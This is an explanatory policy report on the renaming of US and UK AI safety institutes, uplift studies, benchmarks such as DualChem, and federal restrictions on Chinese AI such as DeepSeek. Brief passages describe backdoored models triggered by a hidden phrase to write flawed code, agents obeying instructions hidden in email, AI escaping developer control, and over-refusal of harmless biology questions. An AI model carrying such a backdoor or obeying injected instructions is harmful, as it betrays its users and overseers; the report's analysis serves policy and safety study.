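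Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that research on fairness mostly measures how well a product works. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. When people wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English, its responses were 9% worse on comprehension and 25% worse on demeaning content. In another study, she and other colleagues asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Women appeared in 16% of the pictures, although they hold about 44% of those jobs in the United States.

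Newer models may do better than the old ones in these studies, but Smith's argument holds either way. A benefits office chatbot that misunderstands some callers is faulty, and an engineer can measure that fault without taking a political position. How many women an image generator should show is more open to dispute, because someone first has to choose between matching the workforce and some other standard. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, saw a risk for NIST itself, which has long guarded its reputation for keeping politics out of its science.

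### The six tasks of June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. The center would stay inside NIST and be the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The statement also lists six tasks for the center.

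The institute's May 2024 strategy covered a wide range of risks, including those to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to the standards body ANSI's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* describes the work as testing advanced models, writing guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, and doing technical research.

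1. Guidelines and voluntary standards: narrowed. The center would write guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems" and help industry to develop voluntary standards. The institute had also worked on both, but its guidelines were supposed to cover safety as well as security. A guide to preventing the theft of a model clearly fits the new task, while a guide to preventing invented test results in patient summaries doesn't.

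2. Agreements with developers, and tests of their models: continued in form, narrowed in subject. The institute had signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the center would make more of them. It would also lead the government's unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. In these it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. Public safety and individual rights are no longer mentioned.

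3. Comparing American and foreign AI: mostly new. Testing American models was the institute's existing job. The center would also assess the systems of "adversary" countries, track how widely people adopt foreign AI, and report on the state of international competition. The last two are closer to economic intelligence than to testing. A model can win a large share of the world market without being dangerous to anyone.

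4. Flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI: new. The center would look for security vulnerabilities, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors, which are hidden features that let somebody get into a system or change its behavior. NIST had always included attacks on AI systems among its concerns. What was new was a standing task that depends on a system's country of origin.

5. Working with other agencies: continued. In November 2023 NIST (2023) had already said that the institute would work with other agencies on evaluating AI, and Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 connected it with defense and intelligence agencies. The June list names the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence community and the White House science office. It includes no health, labor or civil rights agency, although the center could presumably still work with one.

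6. Representing the United States abroad: new, and nearly the opposite of the old job. The institute had planned to share best practices with allied countries and to bring its testing methods into line with theirs. The center would instead guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

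By this count, one task continued, two became narrower and three were mostly or entirely new. Some of the institute's earlier work has no obvious place on the list. For example, none of the six tasks mentions watermarking, a way of marking AI-generated content so that people can tell it from the real thing. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had talked about watermarking in March 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

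Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the center's main role was "more or less the same", since it would still test models, write guidance and deal with industry. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also saw the core mission continuing. The group welcomed this as a sign of support from both parties.

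Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, took the opposite view a month later. He argued that the new name marked a shift away from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public, and toward innovation, speed and global competition.

Both sides have a point. FedScoop compared activities, and someone who tested models for the institute in May 2025 could expect to do the same for the center in July. Carvao compared the purposes of the two bodies, which had changed a good deal. The list of tasks supports him most clearly on foreign policy and less on weapons and hacking, since the institute had a national security role well before Trump took office.

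NIST described the change more plainly than Lutnick did. That month, it gave its outside advisory committee a slide saying that Lutnick planned to reform the institute, that the center would be industry's main contact, and that the center would stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). The slide left out Lutnick's explanation of why reform was necessary.

### Lutnick's complaint about national security

Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

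Lutnick's statement is wrong as a description of the AI Safety Institute. NIST doesn't regulate, the institute's agreements with companies were voluntary, and developers could ignore its guidance. His claim about regulation is stronger if he meant the wider Commerce Department. Biden's reporting duty for the largest models and the short-lived export control on model weights were both compulsory and rested on national security. But calling national security a "guise" requires some evidence that Biden's officials had another motive, and Lutnick offered none.

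The charge of censorship is harder to connect to specific work, since Lutnick gave no example. He may have meant NIST's work on disinformation and hateful content. But NIST had mostly presented that work as part of trustworthy AI, with national security as a secondary theme, and its advice was voluntary too. A defender of Lutnick could reasonably argue that government advice is never entirely voluntary for a company that hopes to sell to the government, but that concern applies equally to the center's own voluntary agreements.

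The statement also contains a tension. Right after complaining about limits imposed for national security, Lutnick promised that the center would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Most of the six tasks concern weapons, hacking, foreign adversaries or cooperation with defense and intelligence agencies. Carvao (2025) pointed out the tension the next day, calling the language "somewhat contradictory" because innovators apparently both would and wouldn't have to meet the same standards.

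The two halves are compatible if Lutnick objected only to officials who used national security as a pretext for controlling other things, such as what chatbots say about politics, and was happy to test for real threats. The restriction to "demonstrable risks" is consistent with this reading. The contradiction also mattered less in practice than on paper, because the center had no more power than the institute to force a company to meet a standard.

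### A new name for the consortium

The institute's research consortium kept "Safety Institute" in its name for almost a year after the institute was renamed. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, to reflect what the agency called "newly expanded goals". The consortium would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) cited Executive Order 14179 and the White House's AI Action Plan as grounds, and told existing members they might have to sign amendments reflecting the consortium's "refocused direction".

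In the 2023 notice, NIST wanted techniques and metrics to "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The 2026 notice has almost the same sentence, but without the words "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", so the techniques and metrics are now to "promote the development and use of AI".

The list of expertise changed in the same way, from 17 areas in 2023 to 11 on NIST's current application page. Besides the three terms whose removal *Wired* reported in 2025, NIST has removed trustworthy AI, red teaming, human-AI teamwork, and socio-technical methods, and has added "security vulnerabilities". This is the clearest case in these documents of "security" directly replacing "safety".

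Since Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence", the page has also included an invitation to experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology" (measurement). The form still has a question about what "AI expertise" an applicant can offer.

The projects changed less than the vocabulary. NIST says in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the earlier work will continue, and that it expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so there had presumably been a lull. Three of the six task groups deal with fairly neutral technical matters: draft standards for testing, gaps in evaluation methods, and templates for documenting data and models. A fourth is developing tools to assess AI's risks and impacts. A fifth is the chemical and biological security group from the consortium's earlier years, which NIST is restarting.

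The sixth group is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The group's subjects include misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. NIST's stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. The consortium can therefore still study bias and misinformation, at least when they could mislead an analyst.

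The amended agreement leaves members little freedom to describe any of this in public. It gives them a fixed text that states the aim as "innovative and secure" AI. They may also repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST a draft of any opinion piece for clearance.

### Britain and the international network

Britain dropped "safety" more than three months before the United States. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The official documents give reasons other than following Washington, and the two governments explained their name changes quite differently. Britain's change still looked like a response to Washington because of its timing and because Britain had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

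Kyle presented the new name as a better label for the same work. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle listed its subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Lutnick, by contrast, presented the US change as a break with a bad past, and his list of tasks doesn't mention ordinary crime.

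The two governments also handled bias differently. The British institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department were addressing both. One of those programs, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, funds work to reduce discrimination by AI. Kyle didn't suggest that such research was ideological. In the United States, NIST had reportedly told its research partners to shift their focus from fairness to "ideological bias".

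Kyle's explanation didn't satisfy everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, where experts worried that the government was moving from safety to national security. The newspaper reported that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias, but Kyle's position was that it never had. In the government's formal statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described weapons, hacking and crime as the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

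Britain also used "security" more broadly than the United States did. In both the statement and the letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and Kyle said the country could not ignore this. The British institute's remit would therefore include an AI system that escapes its developers' control without an adversary's help. Lutnick's statement has nothing equivalent. Its closest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", refers to AI from adversary countries, whereas Kyle told his institute to test models "wherever they come from".

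The American name contains neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick chose "standards", NIST's traditional business, and "innovation", the administration's priority. Only the British replaced "safety" with "security" in their institute's name.

The international network of such institutes also chose a new name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, had founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for testing methods to keep up with the technology.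 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's mission was to build trust, which the government considers vital to the adoption of AI.

Nobody in that announcement complained about censorship, regulation or the old name. The network may have changed its name for a practical reason, since two of its leading members no longer had a "safety institute". All the members could accept the word "measurement", whether they worried more about accidents, foreign adversaries or falling behind. The UK AI Security Institute says that the network now concentrates on the science behind evaluation. The network's members later met in Seoul to continue work on shared best practices for testing.

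## What makes an AI risk "demonstrable"?

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". It gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but did not define "demonstrable". Depending on how officials understand the word, it could cover most of the twelve risks on NIST's 2024 list or exclude two of the department's own three examples.

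### Three possible meanings

In the strictest sense, an AI risk is demonstrable only if the harm has already happened. Invented facts qualify, since lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up. NIST has some interest in events like this. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people about "super intelligence" incidents, which include attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Biological and chemical weapons don't qualify because, although terrorists have used nerve agents, no publicly known attack of either kind has depended on AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an attack as still to come.

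In a looser sense, a risk is demonstrable if a test can show the capability behind the harm. The suffix "-able" favors this reading, because it suggests something a person could show, whether or not anyone has. Hacking qualifies, since a tester can put a model in a practice network and see whether it breaks in. Unequal treatment also qualifies, and Berkeley researchers tested for it by comparing ChatGPT's answers in ten varieties of English.

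In the loosest sense, a risk is demonstrable if there is a credible path from the model to the harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Musheno, 2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Under this definition, whether a capability is dangerous depends on who is using the model. A chatbot can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it brings an ordinary person no closer to a nuclear weapon, though it might help a government that already has scientists and reactors.

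| Risk | Has it happened? | Can a test show the capability? | Is there a credible path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly; the evidence is better for written work than for lab work | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | No | Partly, through written questions | Yes |
| Invented facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worse answers for some groups of users | Probably | Yes | Yes |
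| AI acting outside its developers' control | Yes, since 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The department can't have meant the strictest definition, because two of its own examples would fail it. Its examples meet both of the other definitions, at least in part, but so do invented facts and worse answers for some users. The word "demonstrable" therefore doesn't explain why the center's tasks leave out those risks. They are left out because a phrase just before that word in the statement limits these tests to capabilities that "may pose risks to national security". The word "may" also suggests that the department didn't expect the center to have proof of harm before investigating.

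In practice the center probably combines the second and third meanings. The Belfer Center says that risk teams at the American center and its British counterpart now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a "credible concern". Testing a model for weapons knowledge makes little sense unless someone has first imagined how an attacker would use it.

### The argument for the standard

The center's staff have made the best case for insisting on measurement, although they weren't defending the phrase. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluators don't specify precisely what they measure. A developer may say that a model is good at mathematical reasoning after measuring only how many math problems it got right. Claims about danger have the same weakness. The claim that a model helps terrorists is hard to check, but other researchers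 can repeat a test that compares how many chemistry questions people answer correctly with and without the model.

Requiring evidence also keeps attention away from dangers that sound worse than they are. Musheno's example is a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. The work took expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory screening. Musheno concludes that it is hard to argue from this experiment that a novice will soon be able to make a biological weapon, though AI may well strengthen a laboratory that is already capable.

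The center also has limited capacity, so it can't investigate every danger people suggest. It needed outside help to build one chemistry test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, told FedScoop that his company had the capacity to build good evaluations, while the government brought knowledge of the risks and the power to convene people (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

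### The argument against it

One objection is that good tests are slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that getting approval to work with human subjects, running the experiments and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. A careful study can therefore be out of date by the time it appears. This seems to me the most serious practical problem with the standard, and hiring more staff would only partly solve it.

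Rare disasters pose a different problem, because there is no record to learn from. Anthropic dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. It added safeguards to keep its most advanced model from helping with CBRN weapons when it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop them. Nobody had shown that the model did so, and under a strict "demonstrable" standard the company would have waited for that evidence before adding the safeguards.

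Precaution can also leave harmless questions unanswered. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) tracked how models respond to hazardous and harmless biology questions. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless ones until early November 2026, when the share rose to about 57%. Students and researchers presumably asked many similar questions and didn't get answers.

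People may also assume that a risk does not exist because no one has tested for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that underestimating AI can lead to complacency and too little spending on safety, and that a weak study can miss a real effect. The center has no task that covers invented test results in patient summaries, so it is unlikely to publish evidence about them even if they are common.

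### How an uplift study works

For weapons, the most direct evidence comes from an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task when they have an AI model. The basic design comes from medical trials:

1. Researchers choose the participants, the task and the comparison. They can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills or ask for written work. The comparison is usually the internet without an AI model.
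2. They divide the participants at random. In a trial with 153 novices, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, checked earlier laboratory experience on a 30-point scale. One group averaged 4.3 and the other 4.6, so neither had much of a head start.
3. Both groups attempt the same task under the same conditions, except that one has the model.
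4. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.
5. The researchers compare the scores and work out whether chance could explain the difference.

Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 out of 100 succeed with it. The uplift is ten percentage points, and the success rate is 1.5 times as high. Some researchers instead report odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds rise from 20/80 to 30/70, which is 1.7 times as high, so the same result sounds bigger.

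Keeping AI away from the comparison group has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. Either would make the measured uplift too small. Poorly motivated participants can also distort the result.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection gave the comparison group an existing model, Kimi K3, because it wanted to know how much risk its own release would add. That is a reasonable question for a developer, but the difference between the two models could be zero even if both helped novices a great deal.

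### What the studies have found

Early trials found little evidence that AI models help people plan biological attacks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit over the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

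Later models helped much more with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the models did better still on their own.

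In a British study that Musheno cites, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those with only the internet. If one in ten people had succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would have succeeded with the model.

The laboratory results are weaker. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold improvement across their tasks, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning people did worse with the models, to 2.62. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that the trial had limited power to detect a difference because so many people in both groups failed to complete the whole workflow. Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten participants try to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. The group with AI appeared to do better, but groups of five are too small to prove much.

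A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose 5% of novices can finish a task unaided and a model doubles this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The numerator reflects random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. The whole study would need more than 860 people, over five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A model could therefore double the number of successful novices and still fail to produce a "demonstrable" effect in a fairly large laboratory trial.

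*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. In this example, that would raise the required sample size to more than 700 people per group. The stricter level would prevent some false alarms, but a study of the same size would miss more real effects.

Even a large study shows only what a particular model did for particular people on a particular task. In a trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 but 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

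### NIST's draft on uplift

NIST is taking public comments on SP 2400-801, its November 2026 draft on evaluating uplift, until 22 February 2027.

Researchers would benefit from an agreed vocabulary. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND counts any improvement in human performance from AI as uplift, while Britain's institute has used the term for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, measured without human participants. Because these definitions differ, officials can't sensibly combine the results.

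Shared methods would make studies easier to compare, but they can't show that any given model is dangerous or determine how much uplift is too much. If a model doubles a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, somebody still has to decide whether that matters.

### Benchmarks and NIST AI 800-2

Uplift studies are expensive, so evaluators often begin with a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for a model. In January 2026 the center released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarks that software can run and grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. The center recommends these tests particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but says they "cannot meet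 all AI evaluation objectives".

The draft has had some influence abroad. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, cites it in a guide to automated evaluations. The network values these tests because evaluators can run them on a large scale and treat different models consistently.

A benchmark can show that a model answers certain questions correctly, but not what a person would manage to do with the answers. An average score may also hide unreliable behavior, a subject researchers at Princeton raised with the center in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

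Old benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish well between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. An overall score can therefore barely change while a model improves at these tasks.

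There is also statistical uncertainty. NIST AI 800-3, a separate publication, tests a more precise way to estimate it, using 22 leading models and three general benchmarks.

### DualChem

In DualChem, which Scale released in October 2026, Scale and the center combined a benchmark with a measure of uplift. They had signed the research agreement in February 2025. FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's web page still uses the word "safety" in its title, "Evaluating AI Safety in Dual-Use Chemistry".

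DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, each of which could come from a legitimate researcher or from somebody planning harm. Chemists wrote them, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they got about 50% right on average, and that the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

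On written questions, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. This substantial gain fits the results in biology, but it doesn't show that the participants could have done the work in a laboratory, let alone made a weapon.

The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of risk severity also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. These results are good evidence that identifying a risk is not enough to make a model refuse.

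The results don't show how often the models should have refused. Every question has a legitimate use, so a model that refused all 600 would be useless to honest chemists. Whether a model should answer depends on who is asking, which it usually can't verify.

Fenkell says that Scale kept the test data private so that models couldn't learn the answers in advance. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. The refusal results may also soon be out of date. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so the center would have to repeat such tests after a model's release to know whether its safeguards still worked.

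## How did AI from foreign adversaries become a risk category?

Two of the six tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the center in June 2025 depend on which country a model comes from. One is to compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, and the other is to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. A benchmark like DualChem, by contrast, gives a model the same score regardless of who built it.

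This category was new in federal AI policy because officials treat a model's known origin as a reason for suspicion, whatever the model can do. Origin had mattered earlier mainly when it was unknown, as in NIST's 2024 list of twelve risks, which included components from suppliers that nobody had vetted or could trace.

The department also asked for less evidence of risk when a system came from an adversary. It wanted tests of dangerous capabilities to focus on "demonstrable risks", but it told the center to consider even "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' systems. It didn't say which countries were adversaries, though federal law already included lists of them.

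### The lists of adversaries

In 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which lets the Secretary of Commerce review deals involving foreign information technology. *Commerce Releases Rule for Reviewing Technology Transactions*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes the 2021 rule that put the order into practice. The rule covers technology from anyone under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". To be banned, a deal must also pose an "undue or unacceptable risk", so the technology's origin can prompt a review but doesn't justify a ban by itself.

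The department named five countries and one person, the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, as foreign adversaries. The list applies only to that executive order and the rules under it, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Secretary can change the list at any time.

Defense law has a shorter list of "covered nations", which Congress wrote in 2018 to keep certain magnets, tungsten and tantalum from those countries out of military equipment (U.S. Code, 2022). The Justice Department has a third list, which applies only to rules on sensitive personal data (eCFR, *Determination of Countries of Concern*).

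| List | Who is on it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's foreign adversaries | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Nicolás Maduro | Deals involving foreign information technology |
| Covered nations in defense law | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Magnets and metals in military equipment |
| Justice Department's countries of concern | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | Access to Americans' sensitive data |

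Nearly all the concern is about China, which is on every list, so the differences between the lists have little practical effect. Cuba, for example, is on only some of them, but it has no leading AI company.

Congress also created a way to remove foreign products from government computers. Mayer Brown (2025) traces this process to 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The next year, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which set up a council with members from seven parts of the government, according to the Federal Register. The council can recommend that agencies stop buying a product or remove it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security then decides whether to order civilian agencies to do so.

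### DeepSeek R1

None of these rules was written for chatbots. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. R1 performed about as well as its American rivals at a much lower reported cost. People could use it through DeepSeek's app or download its weights and run it themselves.

State governments reacted within weeks. By 18 February, officials in Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One state's order barred employees and contractors from using DeepSeek on state equipment and barred anyone from using it over state wireless networks.

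Federal agencies at first decided individually whether to block DeepSeek. The Commerce Department was among those that did so in 2025, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026).

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House turned from devices to models. It asked the center to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results where appropriate. It also repeated the June task on backdoors and malign influence, and told the center to help intelligence agencies collect information on advanced AI projects abroad. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the plan as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

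In the same plan, the White House made a good argument for open weights, which is that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they can't send to the vendor of a closed model. The argument applies equally to Chinese open models, since a hospital that runs R1 on its own computers doesn't need to send DeepSeek anything.

### Five dangers in one category

"Adversary AI" covers at least five different dangers, and only some of them remain when Americans run a Chinese model on their own machines.

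The simplest danger is that data goes to China. DeepSeek's servers are there, and Chinese law gives government cyber and intelligence services wide access to companies' systems. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin warned in a July 2026 order that prompts from federal employees could provide "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programs. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. The danger comes from DeepSeek's online service. Downloaded weights are a file of numbers, so they can't send data anywhere by themselves, although the software around them can.

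A backdoor is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then to write code with a subtle security flaw. The backdoor would be in the weights, so it would still be there after an American company downloaded them.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a phrase. Suppose the trigger is three words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible triggers is:

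10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10¹²

A tester who tried a thousand of them every second would need about 32 years to get through the list. Researchers can also look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, but no method can yet guarantee that a model has none. Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a much weaker claim than that someone has found any.

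A model can also be easy to attack even if no one planned it that way. An AI agent that reads email may obey instructions a criminal has hidden in a message, and the center has found DeepSeek's models more prone to this than American ones. The weakness is in the weights, though whoever runs the model can add filters and limit what the agent may do. Flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which Mullin also mentioned, don't affect someone who only downloads the weights.

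A model may give censored or slanted answers because its developer filters what the online service shows or trained the model to avoid certain subjects. Running downloaded weights avoids the filter but not the effects of the training. An American company can retrain the model if it notices the problem.

The final risk is dependence on a rival's technology. Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC* in July that American companies were increasingly turning to Chinese models to save money, and that the government wanted to restrict this. A downloaded copy will keep working even if relations between the two countries collapse. But a company that has built its products around Chinese models may need the next version, and the developer can decide not to release it.

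| Danger | Chinese company's online service | Open weights on American machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to servers in China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| Hidden backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| Weak resistance to attack | Yes | Yes, but the operator can add defenses |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Partly; retraining can reduce them |
| Dependence on a rival | Yes | Less, and mainly for new versions |

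### From device bans to federal law

In June 2025, Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill was a response to reports that DeepSeek and other companies were storing American users' data in China. The bill would give the council from the 2018 law 60 days to list all AI that a foreign adversary had "produced or developed", and would require it to update the list at least every 180 days.

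The bill is the clearest example of treating a model's origin as the risk. It takes its definition of "foreign adversary" from the defense list of covered nations and includes no test of whether a model is dangerous. To get a model removed from the bill's list of models, the owner would have to show that it didn't come from an adversary, and evidence that it was harmless wouldn't help.

The definition of an adversary "entity" includes any company in which people or companies from a listed country own at least 20%, so a California startup with one large investor in Shanghai could qualify.

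Despite its name, the No Adversarial AI Act would require agency heads only to "review and consider" excluding and removing listed AI systems, though Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) describes it as an attempt to prohibit agencies from using them. Agency heads could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical work.

That August, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi tried to add a similar provision to a larger bill in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* lists the Senate bill as still in committee. Another Senate bill would cover only DeepSeek's application and its successors, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

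A narrower ban got through because Congress put it in the annual defense authorization act, one of the few bills that Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call "must-pass". The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gives the text of the main provision, which set three requirements, all with a deadline of 30 days:

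- The Secretary of Defense had to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer or High Flyer's affiliates from the department's systems.
- Contractors had to stop using the same AI in their work for the department.
- The Secretary had to consider similar guidance for AI from other companies, including any based in a covered nation, if it posed a risk to national security.

The ban is therefore automatic only for DeepSeek and its corporate family. For other Chinese companies, the Secretary must first find a risk, much as under the Commerce Department's 2021 rule. Another provision of the act prohibits intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

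Whether the ban applies to a contractor depends on the job. A programmer may not use a DeepSeek model to write software for the Navy, but may use it to write software for a supermarket. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* compares the provision with the 2019 defense act's ban on equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The AI ban may be harder to follow, because a contractor can identify a router by its label but may not know which model a coding tool uses.

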